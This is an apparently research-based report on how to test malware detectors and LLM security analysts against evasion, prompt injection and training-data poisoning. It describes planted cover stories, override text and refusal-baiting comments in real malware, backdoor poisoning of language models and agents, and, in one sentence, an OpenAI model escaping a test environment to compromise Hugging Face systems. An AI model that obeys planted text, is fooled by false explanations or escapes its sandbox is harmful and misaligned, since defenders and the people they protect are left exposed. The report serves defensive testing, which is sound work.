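Attacks that work on research models often do much worse against antivirus products. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Hrdonka and Jureček, 2026) collects several earlier results. One attack on Windows malware evaded MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, 97.72% of the time, but evaded three leading antivirus products only 32% to 48% of the time. Another attack evaded a decision-tree model 53.84% of the time, but evaded leading antivirus engines only 2.31%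 of the time on average.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Breaking the Black Box*, which examined how 11 antivirus products scan Windows programs without running them. For 93.26% of the malware samples, detection depended on fewer than 20 bytes. An attacker can add harmless content until a substitute model no longer flags the file, but the product will still block it if those few bytes remain. Conversely, changing those bytes may get the file past the product while the substitute still flags it, because so little of the file has changed.

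A substitute can therefore agree with a product on nearly every ordinary file and still be a poor guide to evading it. Yang and colleagues trained substitutes to predict both the product's verdict and which parts of a file it relied on. Changes guided by these substitutes evaded the products 83.78% of the time on average. The substitutes' agreement with the products fell by only 1.59% over seven months. The study did not cover monitoring of running programs, so its results apply to only one layer of each product.

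Other attacks add to a program without changing what is already there. A Windows program carries a list of the system functions it imports, and many detectors use this list as evidence. In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) added entries to malware's import lists that are typical of a chosen kind of harmless software, such as office tools. They built their own detector from 3,799 programs, and it caught 87.5% of malware before the attack. After 20 additions, chosen separately for each file, it caught 30%, and after 50 it caught 5%.

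The choice of imports mattered more than the number. Adding the 20 most common imports from the chosen category lowered detection only to 69%, and adding 20 at random had almost no effect. The results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points for 20 added imports.

Dautartas and colleagues then modified ten real malware files, adding 50 imports to each, and submitted them to VirusTotal. The average number of engines that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3, out of about 71. Ten files is a small sample, and the experiment did not control for the effect of modifying a file at all. Adding the imports required rebuilding the import table and appending two new sections, which might have stopped some signatures from matching, regardless of which imports were added.

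Scano and colleagues submitted 100 malicious Android apps to VirusTotal, then, as a control, submitted the same apps with a new digital signature and no change to the code. The average share of engines that flagged an app fell from 27% to 22%. With DroidBreaker's modifications, it fell to 13%. Re-signing alone therefore accounted for 5 points of the 14-percentage-point drop.

An average over 70 engines also hides large differences between them, so a company that relies on one product needs the result for that product. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, most of the ten leading antivirus products resisted the attacks well, while some other engines on VirusTotal missed many of the modified files.

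### A model trained against Microsoft Defender

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, a researcher at the security company Outflank presented a language model that writes new evasive programs instead of altering existing ones. Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* (2025) describes the programs as loaders, small programs that start other malicious code. The model learned by trial and error, writing programs and receiving rewards based on how Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a security product for company computers, responded to them.

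After three months of work, the finished model got past Microsoft Defender about 8% of the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* (2025). *Training Specialist Models* (Avery, 2025) puts the cost of the final training at $250 for an initial stage of learning from examples and $1,100 for reinforcement learning. The model had 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as the model that produced those examples.

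An 8% success rate is more serious if the attacker can make many attempts. An attacker with a private copy of the product would need 12 or 13 attempts on average to get one success, but on a company's live system the failed attempts might raise alerts first. The figure is also more than a year old and comes from a small model, so it is probably a low estimate of what this method can do now.

### Linux programs

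Researchers have studied Linux malware much less than Windows malware. Hrdonka and Jureček wrote a generator that modifies a Linux program, keeps the variants that MalConv scores lowest, and repeats the process. It evaded MalConv with 105 of the 155 test files (67.74%) that the model had detected before modification.

Hrdonka and Jureček switched different types of file modification on and off to find out what the model had learned. Adding text strings typical of harmless programs worked best for evading detection, almost regardless of their position in the file. Adding random data worked in only 3.87% of cases, and swapping instructions for equivalent ones never worked. Strings from harmless programs outside the training set worked as well as strings from inside it, so an attacker would not need the training data.

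However, the target was a weak detector, a copy of MalConv that the researchers had trained on only 882 files. The final test set contained no harmless programs, so the experiment could not measure a false-alarm rate. The researchers also left for future work deeper tests of whether the altered programs still ran. The experiment is more useful for finding what a detector relies on than for estimating how often Linux malware would evade a product.

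### Altered files that no longer work

Counting a broken program as a success overstates how well an attack works. Many researchers check only that an altered app installs and opens. Scano and colleagues went further by running each original app and its altered version on a real phone for four minutes, looking for fatal errors in the logs, and checking that every system call recorded from the original also appeared in the altered version.

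The researchers applied these checks to their own attack and to three earlier ones. ADE, from 2020, inserts and disguises individual components, while AdvDroidZero, from 2023, adds larger pieces copied from harmless apps. The figures for DroidBreaker come from its white-box version.

| Attack | Passed basic checks | Ran without errors in the logs | Made the same system calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
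| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, repaired code | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

All 100 ADE apps passed the basic checks, but only 8 of the 50 that the researchers ran behaved like the original apps. Pierazzi and colleagues' original code produced only four apps from 100 attempts against one detector and none against another. For the repaired version, Scano and colleagues report 32 working apps in their table but 38 in their text. They were also comparing rival attacks with their own, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

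AdvDroidZero evaded one detector with 84% of apps from 2018, but Scano and colleagues estimate its real success at 48% after allowing for apps that no longer worked.

A tester can spot this fault by making the checks stricter and seeing whether the success rate falls. The original file needs to go through the same checks, because some malware does nothing in a test environment even before it is altered. Two of DroidBreaker's four failures were apps that also broke when they were unpacked and rebuilt without changes.

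### Samples that are too old

*REPLICANT* criticises earlier work on Android attacks for testing against malware from a single period. Real malware changes over time, and vendors retrain their detectors. Some have analysts label the files that the model classifies with the least confidence, then retrain it on those labels.

Results can differ sharply between malware from different years. With up to 40 queries per app, AdvDroidZero evaded three detectors in an average of 81% of cases for apps from 2018, but 31% for apps from 2020 to 2022. DroidBreaker's rate hardly changed, at 95% and 92%. The age of the apps may not be the only reason for AdvDroidZero's lower rate, because the two data sets also had different rules for labelling an app malicious, and the researchers trained separate detectors on each.

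To check for this fault, a tester can sort the results by the date each sample first appeared. If success depends heavily on the date, a single overall success rate means little. Another warning sign is that a trivial change, such as re-signing the file, works almost as well as the full attack. The product may then be recognising well-known files by their exact contents, in which case the test is a poor measure of its learned component. The tester should also rerun successful files after the next product update to see how long the evasion lasts.

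### Testing one scanner instead of the whole product

Testing one scanner alone can make a product look weaker than it is. Gmail blocks any attachment whose name ends in ".exe" before Magika examines it, so disguising such a file from Magika achieves nothing if the file keeps its name. Similarly, a program that passes a static scan may still be caught when it runs.

The opposite error, judging a whole product by testing one component, is easier to miss. Someone who tested only Gmail's PDF scanner might have found it excellent without noticing that an attacker could keep PDFs from reaching it. Testers can detect this error by sending the same files through the complete product and comparing the results. If the results differ, they can find the cause in logs that record which components examined each file and which one made the decision.

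Suppose the tester of the email filter collects 200 malicious attachments from the past month, and the filter catches 180 of them unmodified. The tester excludes the other 20, because the filter would have missed them anyway. After modification, 90 of the 180 get through, an apparent success rate of 50%. Only 60 of those still work, which lowers the rate to 33%. When the tester opens these 60 on a standard company computer, its antivirus product stops 45. The remaining 15, or 8% of the 180, are complete successes.

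The filter's engineers need the 33% figure because it measures their component, but the company's risk is closer to 8%. The tester should also submit the 180 files with a trivial change that doesn't alter the program's code. If 40 of them get through, much of the filter's apparent strength came from recognising exact copies, and retraining the model won't fix that.

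## Testing language-model analysts with planted text

Some companies have an LLM analyst read attachments that the email filter's detector was unsure about, or logs from the machines that opened them. An attacker can plant text in this material to try to change the analyst's answer, which is called prompt injection.

Planting text in a file takes far less skill than the file modifications in the previous section, which had to keep the program working. Comments don't affect how a script runs, and a compiled program can contain text that it never uses. The tester therefore spends less effort on building the file and more on judging the model's answer.

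### Why the model is exposed

Language models receive instructions and data in the same input, and much of an LLM analyst's data comes from the attacker. The model usually receives a script's code along with its comments. A compiled program is usually too large for the model to read whole, so software extracts readable strings, the names of imported functions and some header fields. The malware's author controls much of this material too.

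Logs have the same weakness, because strangers choose some of the text in them. A web server records the address a visitor requested and the browser name the visitor's software supplied, and a login page may record the usernames people tried. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that a single request can carry both an attack and the text meant to hide it. The attacker needs no account on the system, because the defender's logging delivers the text to the model.

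### Four aims

The crudest planted text is an instruction to return a benign verdict. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early sample containing text that told the model to ignore its previous instructions. The attack failed against the models the company tested.

Planted text can give a false innocent explanation without giving the model an order. It might claim that the file belongs to a legitimate product that needs to behave as it does. A model can follow all its instructions, weigh the claim as evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion.

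Some attackers plant text just to keep the model from reaching a verdict. They may write about a subject that AI companies train their models to avoid, hoping for a refusal, or add fake error messages that might make the model abandon the job. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes spyware that had fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons ahead of its malicious code.

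Attackers can also overload the model with text. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and it may miss a few important lines among many harmless ones. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) mentions a software package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times before its malicious code, apparently to fill the window.

A tester needs to score these aims differently. An order or a false explanation succeeds when it shifts the verdict in the attacker's favor. An attack that makes the model refuse to answer can succeed without a verdict, if the product lets a file through when it gets none.

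### What attackers have planted in real malware

The largest collection comes from Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 samples from four malware families, collected from January 2025 to July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top tells AI tools that the script needs no analysis because it only does a harmless calculation, but the code contains no such calculation. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors.

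Planted text spreads easily because copying it takes no skill. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one such text to an instructor who teaches authorised attack testing. The text turned up in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use by attackers.

In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. The tests didn't measure how many of these files got past AI tools in actual use. The 84 samples are a poor guide to how common the practice is, because Talos finds them with a tool that searches file metadata for signs of AI-related content. That tool would probably miss a false explanation that never mentions AI.

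Fetterman argues that planted text is always detectable because it has to be plain text. This is true of comments addressed to an AI. A false product description is also plain text, but legitimate programs contain product descriptions too, so a scanner would have to determine which are false.

In June 2026, SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, reported a Mac backdoor containing 38 fake system messages (*macOS.Gaslight*, 2026). It linked the backdoor to North Korea with high confidence. The messages imitate the internal format of an AI analysis tool and describe expired credentials, full disks and repeated failures. SentinelLABS concluded that they were meant to make the model stop, cut short or refuse the analysis, but it reported no case of an AI tool doing so. No static engine on VirusTotal detected the sample at the time of the report, but this is not evidence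 that the fake messages worked, since they target language models.

Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) reported on 31 August that ESET had found a request for help with making a nuclear weapon in a comment in a script used against a target in Ukraine. The script belonged to UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, and was meant to install further malware. ESET concluded that the group wanted an AI scanner to refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code, a technique ESET calls GuardBreaker. UAC-0099 had previously checked for conventional analysis tools, and the comment suggests that it expected this target to use AI. ESET gave no example of a scanner that the comment had stopped.

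Refusals delay defenders even when nobody has planted any text. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused, according to Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download, but the change delayed its response. This makes GuardBreaker's aim plausible, but it doesn't show that a comment in a file would cause a refusal, because a real investigation prompted this one.

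### Orders against explanations

Pandey and Bhujang tested four classes of planted text on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. They generated 200 log entries for each test, 120 of them malicious, and added text to one field of each malicious entry. The four classes were direct orders, orders disguised as encoded data, claims that someone in authority had already approved the entry, and imitations of the formatting that marks the end of a log and the start of an official conclusion.

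With a simple prompt and no defence, gpt-4o-mini labelled 82 of the 120 malicious entries (68%) benign when the planted text falsely claimed authority. Imitated formatting succeeded in 17% of cases, while direct orders and disguised orders never succeeded.

The result for direct orders contradicts older research. Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a simple program to simulate an analyst, using success rates based on earlier publications, and it predicted that direct orders would work 92% of the time. A product tested only with direct orders could therefore pass easily and still be vulnerable to other kinds of planted text.

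*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast with malicious programs. The researchers took 50 Windows malware samples and extracted the kind of evidence an LLM analyst would receive. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro called 35 of the 50 malicious. The researchers then added a cover story to each file that presented it as part of a legitimate security product, but left the code and the list of imported functions unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Pro then called 30 of the 35 benign. Direct orders in the same files changed none of the 35 verdicts to benign.

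The cover story leaves the suspicious functions visible but can make them seem normal, because security products also watch other programs, start automatically and send reports over the network. This story, which came closest to explaining the behaviour, turned 82.9% of the verdicts benign, compared with 40.0% for a simpler claim that the file was an academic sample and 51.4% for a claim that it belonged to an authorised security test. It suited Linux malware less well, because many of those samples were built to infect household devices, and Gemini 2.5 Pro called 16 of 40 Linux samples benign.

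Choi and colleagues gave the 35 altered Windows files to two other models. Neither called any of them benign, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro rated 71.4% of them below malicious, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 42.9%. A lower rating matters if analysts review malicious files first, because files marked suspicious then have to wait. These percentages probably overstate the effect of the cover story, because the 35 files were the ones Gemini had originally called malicious, and the other two models may have rated some of them suspicious even without it.

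Both models' confidence also fell for files they still classified as malicious. The average drop was 0.074 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 0.019 for Claude Opus 4.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. A test that recorded only verdicts would not detect this change.

Choi and colleagues reasoned that their files must still work because they had not changed the code, but they left a gap in the study by not running the files to check.

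### A test on a current model

All of these models now have newer successors. OpenAI released gpt-4o-mini in 2024, and the current leading models are GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. The closest thing to a rerun on a current model is Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), which tested Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite.

Canale simulated the logs of a large technology company, with attacks hidden among ordinary activity. Each model received an alert and up to 25 of the events behind it, and could close the alert as benign. Its instructions were to treat every field as untrusted data. Fixed orders planted in the logs caused flash-lite to close one case but did not cause Gemini 4 to close any.

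Canale then had another language model play the attacker and write text for fields that a real attacker would control. The attacking model received only the verdict and tried again if it failed. Of the cases that each model had judged correctly without planted text, flash-lite closed 22% after one attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 17% after one attempt, and the figure was still 17% after four. The texts that worked were plausible excuses, such as a claim that an engineer had authorised the activity.

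| Study | Model | Direct orders | False authority or explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang | gpt-4o-mini | 0% | 68% |
| Choi and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 30 of 35 |
| Canale | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 1 case | 56% within eight attempts |
| Canale | Gemini 4 | 0 cases | 17% within four attempts |

The rates in the last column come from different tasks, and only Canale's attacker could retry, so they don't measure progress from one model to the next. Gemini 4 was judging alerts, so its result doesn't show how it would respond to the cover story in ALIBI's files. Its 17% is four of the 24 cases it had judged correctly, and with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 5% and 37%.

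The pattern in the direct-orders column is more reliable, because it holds in all three studies. Model makers have trained against obvious orders for years. False explanations are harder to train against, because an analyst also has to accept true ones. For example, engineers do run debugging tools on live systems, and security products do monitor other programs.

Without any planted text, flash-lite closed 19 of the 46 attack cases that the attacker could have targeted, and Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28. As with the email filter, a tester should leave these closed cases out of the attack's success rate.

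### Comments and bulk in Cloudflare's test

In March 2026 the internet company Cloudflare found scripts on its platform with thousands of lines of notices to AI, in several languages, stating that the code was safe. Many came from users trying to run private network tunnels through the service. Cloudflare (2026) then took 100 scripts it had confirmed as malicious or abusive, added similar comments in varying amounts, and made 18,400 calls to seven language models. It divided the models into "frontier" and "non-frontier" but didn't name them, so nobody outside the company can tell which have been replaced.

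Adding a few comments reduced detection more than adding many. On average, the models detected 67.3% of the scripts without added comments. Detection fell to 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of a file, but rose to 99% when they made up more than 25%. The weakest model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67% with as few as 20 comments. At 1,000 comments, several models treated the repetition itself as a sign of fraud.

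File size had a larger effect. The models detected nearly all the scripts under 500 kilobytes, but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes, regardless of the comments. The large files contained long stretches of legitimate library code, which either exceeded the context window or made the malicious lines hard to find.

The two findings overlap, which makes the first harder to interpret. Twenty comments are a much smaller share of a large file than of a small one, so the files with less than 1% comments probably included many of the largest. Some of the fall from 67.3% to 53.3% may therefore be due to file size. A tester can separate the two effects by comparing three versions of each file, one without the comments, one with them, and one with the same amount of neutral text instead.

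Cloudflare's test also doesn't measure refusals, because it excluded answers that didn't follow the required format, which probably would have included any refusals. Those excluded answers could be successes for an attacker who wants the model to refuse.

The language of the comments also affected detection. One model detected 14 percentage points more of the scripts when the comments were in Russian, and its output described the language as a sign of social engineering. Other models flagged scripts more often when the comments were in Chinese or Arabic. A product with this bias could raise more false alarms on harmless code written by speakers of those languages, but a test on malicious scripts cannot measure that.

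### Why summaries fail more than labels

Pandey and Bhujang also had gpt-4o-mini summarise each log entry and recommend a response. The summaries were more vulnerable than the labels or the recommendations. Imitated formatting corrupted 96% of the summaries when there was no defence, though it had turned only 17% of the labels benign.

The model labels an entry by choosing from a short list, and one clear sign of an attack may be enough to determine the label. When it summarises an entry, it also has to decide which evidence to include and how to express doubt, and planted text can affect both decisions. In one example, the entry contained an obvious attack on a database, but the model summarised it as routine traffic.

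Part of the difference comes from the scoring. A label failed only if it was benign, whereas a summary failed if it left out the attack, accepted the planted claim or reached a benign conclusion. But gpt-4o-mini doesn't normally leave attacks out of its summaries. When the planted text was a disguised order, which had no effect, none of the summaries failed.

Pandey and Bhujang recorded no explicit benign label in any of the summaries corrupted by imitated formatting, so software that searched for that label would have missed the corruption. A tester needs to list the facts that an accurate summary must contain, such as the type of attack and the machine affected, and check each summary against the list.

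Recommendations failed less often, in 34% of cases when the planted text claimed false authority and 39% when it imitated formatting. But each failure could do more harm, because the model was advising staff to take no action against a real attack.

### What remains after prompt-level defences

The easiest defence is to change the prompt. Pandey and Bhujang first marked where each log field began and ended, and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. They then tried adding a filter that removed suspicious phrases and, separately, restricting the model to fixed answers. Restricting the answers reduced the attacks' average success rate the most, from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% across all attacks and tasks.

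Those averages make the product look safer than it is, because half of the planted texts were direct or disguised orders, which hardly worked in the first place. The second column of figures below averages only the texts that used false authority or imitated formatting.

| Defence | All planted text | Two effective classes | False authority, labels | Imitated formatting, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
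| None | 26.6% | 50.5% | 68% | 96% |
| Fields marked as untrusted | 17.3% | 33.2% | 15% | 75% |
| Marked fields and phrase filter | 13.2% | 22.5% | 22% | 27% |
| Marked fields and fixed answers | 11.8% | 23.5% | 33% | 38% |

Against planted text that works, the best defences still let through more than a fifth of the attacks, and restricting the model to fixed answers has no clear advantage over the filter. For labels, this restriction did worse than marking the fields alone. Pandey and Bhujang argue that it comes too late, because the model has already read the false claim when it chooses an answer.

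Choi and colleagues wrote a more specific prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It warned the model that an attacker might control the strings and metadata, and told it to verify any claim a file made about itself. The number of malicious files that passed as benign fell from 29 to 15 of 35. The prompt made no verdicts worse, so it is worth using, but 42.9% of the files still passed. The test included no harmless files. Real security products also describe themselves, and the experiment doesn't show how many of them the model would wrongly flag as malicious with this prompt.

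Canale's models already had an instruction to treat every field as untrusted data, so the 17% for Gemini 4 and 56% for flash-lite were measured with this kind of defence in place. Security companies commonly offer similar advice, to treat a file's contents as evidence and never as instructions. This addresses planted orders, but a model can follow the advice and still make the mistake of believing a false explanation, because it is already treating the explanation as evidence.

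Filters that check text for prompt injection before it reaches the model also have trouble detecting it. *LogJack* (2026) covers text planted in cloud logs to target AI agents that diagnose faults and can run commands. Planted text formatted as a log entry got past every input filter tested, including those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Choi and colleagues suggest checking the claims with ordinary software. A program can verify whether a file has a valid digital signature from the company it names, then pass the result to the model separately from the file's own text. They didn't build or test this. The check should help against a false company name, but it cannot confirm that an engineer authorised a debugging session. That would require access to a record the attacker cannot edit.

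### Scoring the test

Suppose the tester of the email filter has 100 malicious scripts, and the LLM analyst classifies 80 of them as malicious before any change. The tester then makes two copies of each of those 80, one with a false explanation and one with neutral text of the same length.

With the neutral text, the model calls 76 of the 80 malicious. With the false explanation, it calls 50 malicious, 12 suspicious and 8 benign, and gives no usable answer for the other 10. The false explanation therefore reduces malicious verdicts by 30, compared with 4 for the neutral text, which controls for the effect of adding any text.

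The number of files that reach an employee depends on the rest of the product. If the product holds suspicious files but delivers any that the model gives no answer for, 18 of the 80 get through, or 22.5%. A tester who counted only the 8 benign verdicts would report 10%. ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026) relays ESET's advice that a missing answer should trigger further checks, which would keep the other 10 files out of the inbox until someone had looked at them.

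The tester should repeat each call several times, because Canale found that Gemini 4 could give different answers to the same input even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. An attacker who sends the same file to 1,000 companies needs only some of those answers to be wrong. The tester should also rerun the whole set whenever the supplier changes the model, because a score for one version may not hold for the next.

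## Protecting training data and updates from poisoning

Poisoning changes the model itself, while evasion and prompt injection change only what it reads. A tester protecting the email filter against poisoning first has to find out where the training data comes from and who can add to it.

### Where outsiders can write

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how security companies usually train malware detectors. A company needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, so it buys data from shared feeds such as VirusTotal, to which anyone can submit a file. It may add a smaller private collection checked by its own staff, then trains its model on the result.

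Malware authors already use these services. *Trident* (2026) cites research showing that they often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning tools.

Mail providers also take labels from their users, who mark messages as "spam" or "not spam". In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) used four months of votes from a large provider to study how spammers marked their own messages "not spam" from compromised webmail accounts, which let them keep sending from the same addresses for longer. For example, if a spammer writes to 5,000 people and 3% of them complain, 200 compromised accounts can outvote the 150 complaints.

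| Entry point | What an outsider can write | What the outsider cannot set directly |
|---|---|---|
| Shared malware feed | Any file, harmless or malicious | The file's label |
| Labels voted by scanners | The bytes that scanners react to | The scanners' rules |
| User reports | Votes from accounts they control | Other users' votes |
| Automatic retraining | Files that pass the pipeline's checks | The checks themselves |
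| Web text used to train language models | Public web pages | Which pages the developer keeps |

### Making the model useless

An attacker may want to make a filter so unreliable that people switch it off. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, did this to SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns how strongly each word suggests spam. Apart from a small correction for rare words, it scores a word w as:

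P(w) = H × s / (H × s + S × h)

S and H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training data, and s and h are the numbers of each that contain a given word. The attacker sends emails containing many ordinary words. The filter's owner correctly labels them as spam, so the attacker doesn't need to control the labels.

Suppose the training data holds 5,000 emails of each kind, and a word appears in 2 spam emails and 20 legitimate ones. Its spam score is 0.09. After the filter trains on 101 attack emails containing the word, the score rises to 0.83. When this happens to most words in a language, legitimate email starts to look like spam to the filter.

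The filter misclassified 36% of legitimate email when attack emails made up 1% of its 10,000 training messages. Those emails made up far more than 1% of the words, because each contained about 90,000 different words. At 2% of messages, the attack emails contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original training data. A simple limit on message length would have stopped this version of the attack.

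In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) tested a similar attack on a malware detector that retrains automatically. They added two imports from harmless programs to each malicious file and assumed that the pipeline would then label the files benign. When these files made up 2.85% of the training data, the share of malware that the detector caught fell from 94.7% to 86.0%. The same kind of files did not cause this drop when they were labelled correctly. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* likewise treats correctly labelled evasive files as adversarial training and mislabelled ones as poison.

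The defender could probably detect much of the missed malware again by resetting the detection threshold on trusted data. The threshold had risen from 0.60 to 0.79, and false alarms had fallen along with detections, from 3.2% to 0.9%. The model's ability to rank malicious files above harmless ones had hardly changed, so much of the missed malware probably scored just below the new threshold. A tester should compare the two models at the same false-alarm rate before concluding that poisoning has damaged what the model learned.

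### Changing the verdict on one target

A more selective attacker wants to cause one wrong verdict without visible damage elsewhere. Nelson and colleagues describe a contractor who wants a customer's spam filter to block a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the rival's name and products. In a test with 300 attack emails and a 5,000-message inbox, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target emails changed the verdict on 60% of those emails.

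*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops a version for malware. The attack works because antivirus products often rely on a few bytes, while learned detectors usually weigh the whole file. The attacker changes those few bytes so that antivirus products label the malware harmless, then submits the file and many slightly different copies to a labelling service. A model trained on these files learns to classify similar ones as harmless, including the original malware. The planted copies don't have to run, so they are easier to produce than the evasive files in earlier sections.

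The researchers used 13 antivirus products to label the files and trained eight kinds of detector on the labelled files. They chose 60 targets, half of them malware that the attack was meant to get past the detectors and half harmless programs that it was meant to get blocked. The attack succeeded 56% of the time on average with five planted files per target, and 92% of the time with 100. The detectors' average performance on ordinary files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

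A smaller test on the real VirusTotal service supports this result for getting harmless programs blocked, but not for getting malware labelled benign. Altering 30 harmless files raised the average number of products that flagged them from 0 to 25.9, enough for a malicious label in most data sets. Altering 30 malicious files lowered the average from 52.4 to 29.4, still enough for a malicious label.

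### Planting a backdoor

With a backdoor, the attacker can reuse one hidden pattern, called a trigger, on many malicious files. Severi and colleagues planted backdoors in detectors trained on 600,000 files from the first EMBER data set. They used a clean-label attack, in which every planted file is harmless and correctly labeled. The attacker gives all these files the same unusual combination of feature values, and the model learns to treat that combination as a sign of harmless software. The attacker later adds the combination to malware.

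To choose the trigger, they used a tool that estimates how much each feature contributes to either verdict. The strongest version combined influential features with values that the model linked to neither class, so a modest number of planted files could make the model link those values to one class.

After an attacker planted 6,000 files with a trigger of eight features, the tree-based detector caught less than 3% of the malware it would otherwise have recognised. But this attacker could set any feature to any value found in harmless files. When Severi and colleagues limited the attacker to the 17 features that their tool could change in a real program, the best attack still reduced detection to 56%. Many programs could not carry the trigger, because they were unsuitable for the changes or lost their malicious behaviour. The researchers estimated that an attacker could use up to 47% of existing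 malware.

Later work has refined the choice of planted files and triggers. *RAMP* (2026) cites studies in which the attack grew stronger when the attacker planted harmless files that resembled malware or were hard for a model to learn. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) compares ways of choosing the trigger's values by how well the attack works and how easily data-cleaning tools detect it. A tester who plants randomly chosen files with an arbitrary trigger may therefore underestimate the danger.

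### How many files an attacker needs

If an attack depends on its share of the training data, the attacker needs:

planted files = share × size of the training set

The table applies the studies' shares to a training set of 10 million items, which is at the low end of what Severi and colleagues describe.

| Attack | Planted in the study | Share | Needed among 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues, useless spam filter | 101 emails | 1% | 100,000 |
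| Severi and colleagues, detection under 3% | 6,000 files | 1% | 100,000 |
| Severi and colleagues, detection under 50% | 1,500 files | 0.25% | 25,000 |
| *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, one target | 100 files | 0.06% | 6,000 |

Dolejš and colleagues quote an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day. An attacker who spread 100,000 files over a month would submit about 3,300 a day, or 0.6% of that flow. An attacker with 6,000 files would submit 200 a day, or less than 0.04%. Software can generate either number of files, but getting 100,000 related files through a vendor's selection and duplicate checks would be much harder than getting 6,000 through, so the attack on a single target is more plausible.

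Few systems in the survey by Grosse and colleagues would have let an outsider plant and trigger a backdoor, but a detector trained on public feeds is much more exposed than the average system. Someone flooded VirusTotal with variants of one ransomware family, which shows that attackers can influence the labels from these feeds in practice.

The calculation could still be wrong by a large factor, because none of these malware studies kept the number of planted files fixed while increasing the amount of clean data. If the number of planted files matters more than their share of the data, 100 files might be enough to poison a training set of any size.

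### The finding of about 250 documents

For language models, there is evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successful backdoor made the model output gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

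One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked for every size of model. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

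The number 250 is specific to that experiment. *SilentCall* (2026) planted a backdoor that made an AI agent secretly use one of its software tools. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it commonly worked from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, since the backdoor sometimes failed even when almost half the data was poisoned.

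The training method can also affect whether extra clean data stops a backdoor. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), doubling the clean data stopped a backdoor when each update used the whole training set, but not when it used a small batch. Large models normally train on small batches, so extra clean data is a doubtful defence for them.

Among security products, these results apply most directly to an LLM analyst. Its supplier may have trained it on web pages that anyone could write, and the product's owner may fine-tune it on reports that contain an attacker's text. Even a backdoor that only makes the analyst output gibberish could help an attacker if the product delivers files when it gets no usable verdict. But Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial models receive, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the one they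 tracked. They also did not try to plant a rule such as "call this malware harmless".

The finding is weak evidence about detectors built from decision trees. These models learn by choosing the tests that best sort the whole training set, and 250 files among 10 million might be too few to affect that choice. A tester could find out by planting the same 100 files in training sets of 100,000, 1 million and 10 million files.

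### Attacks on drift detectors

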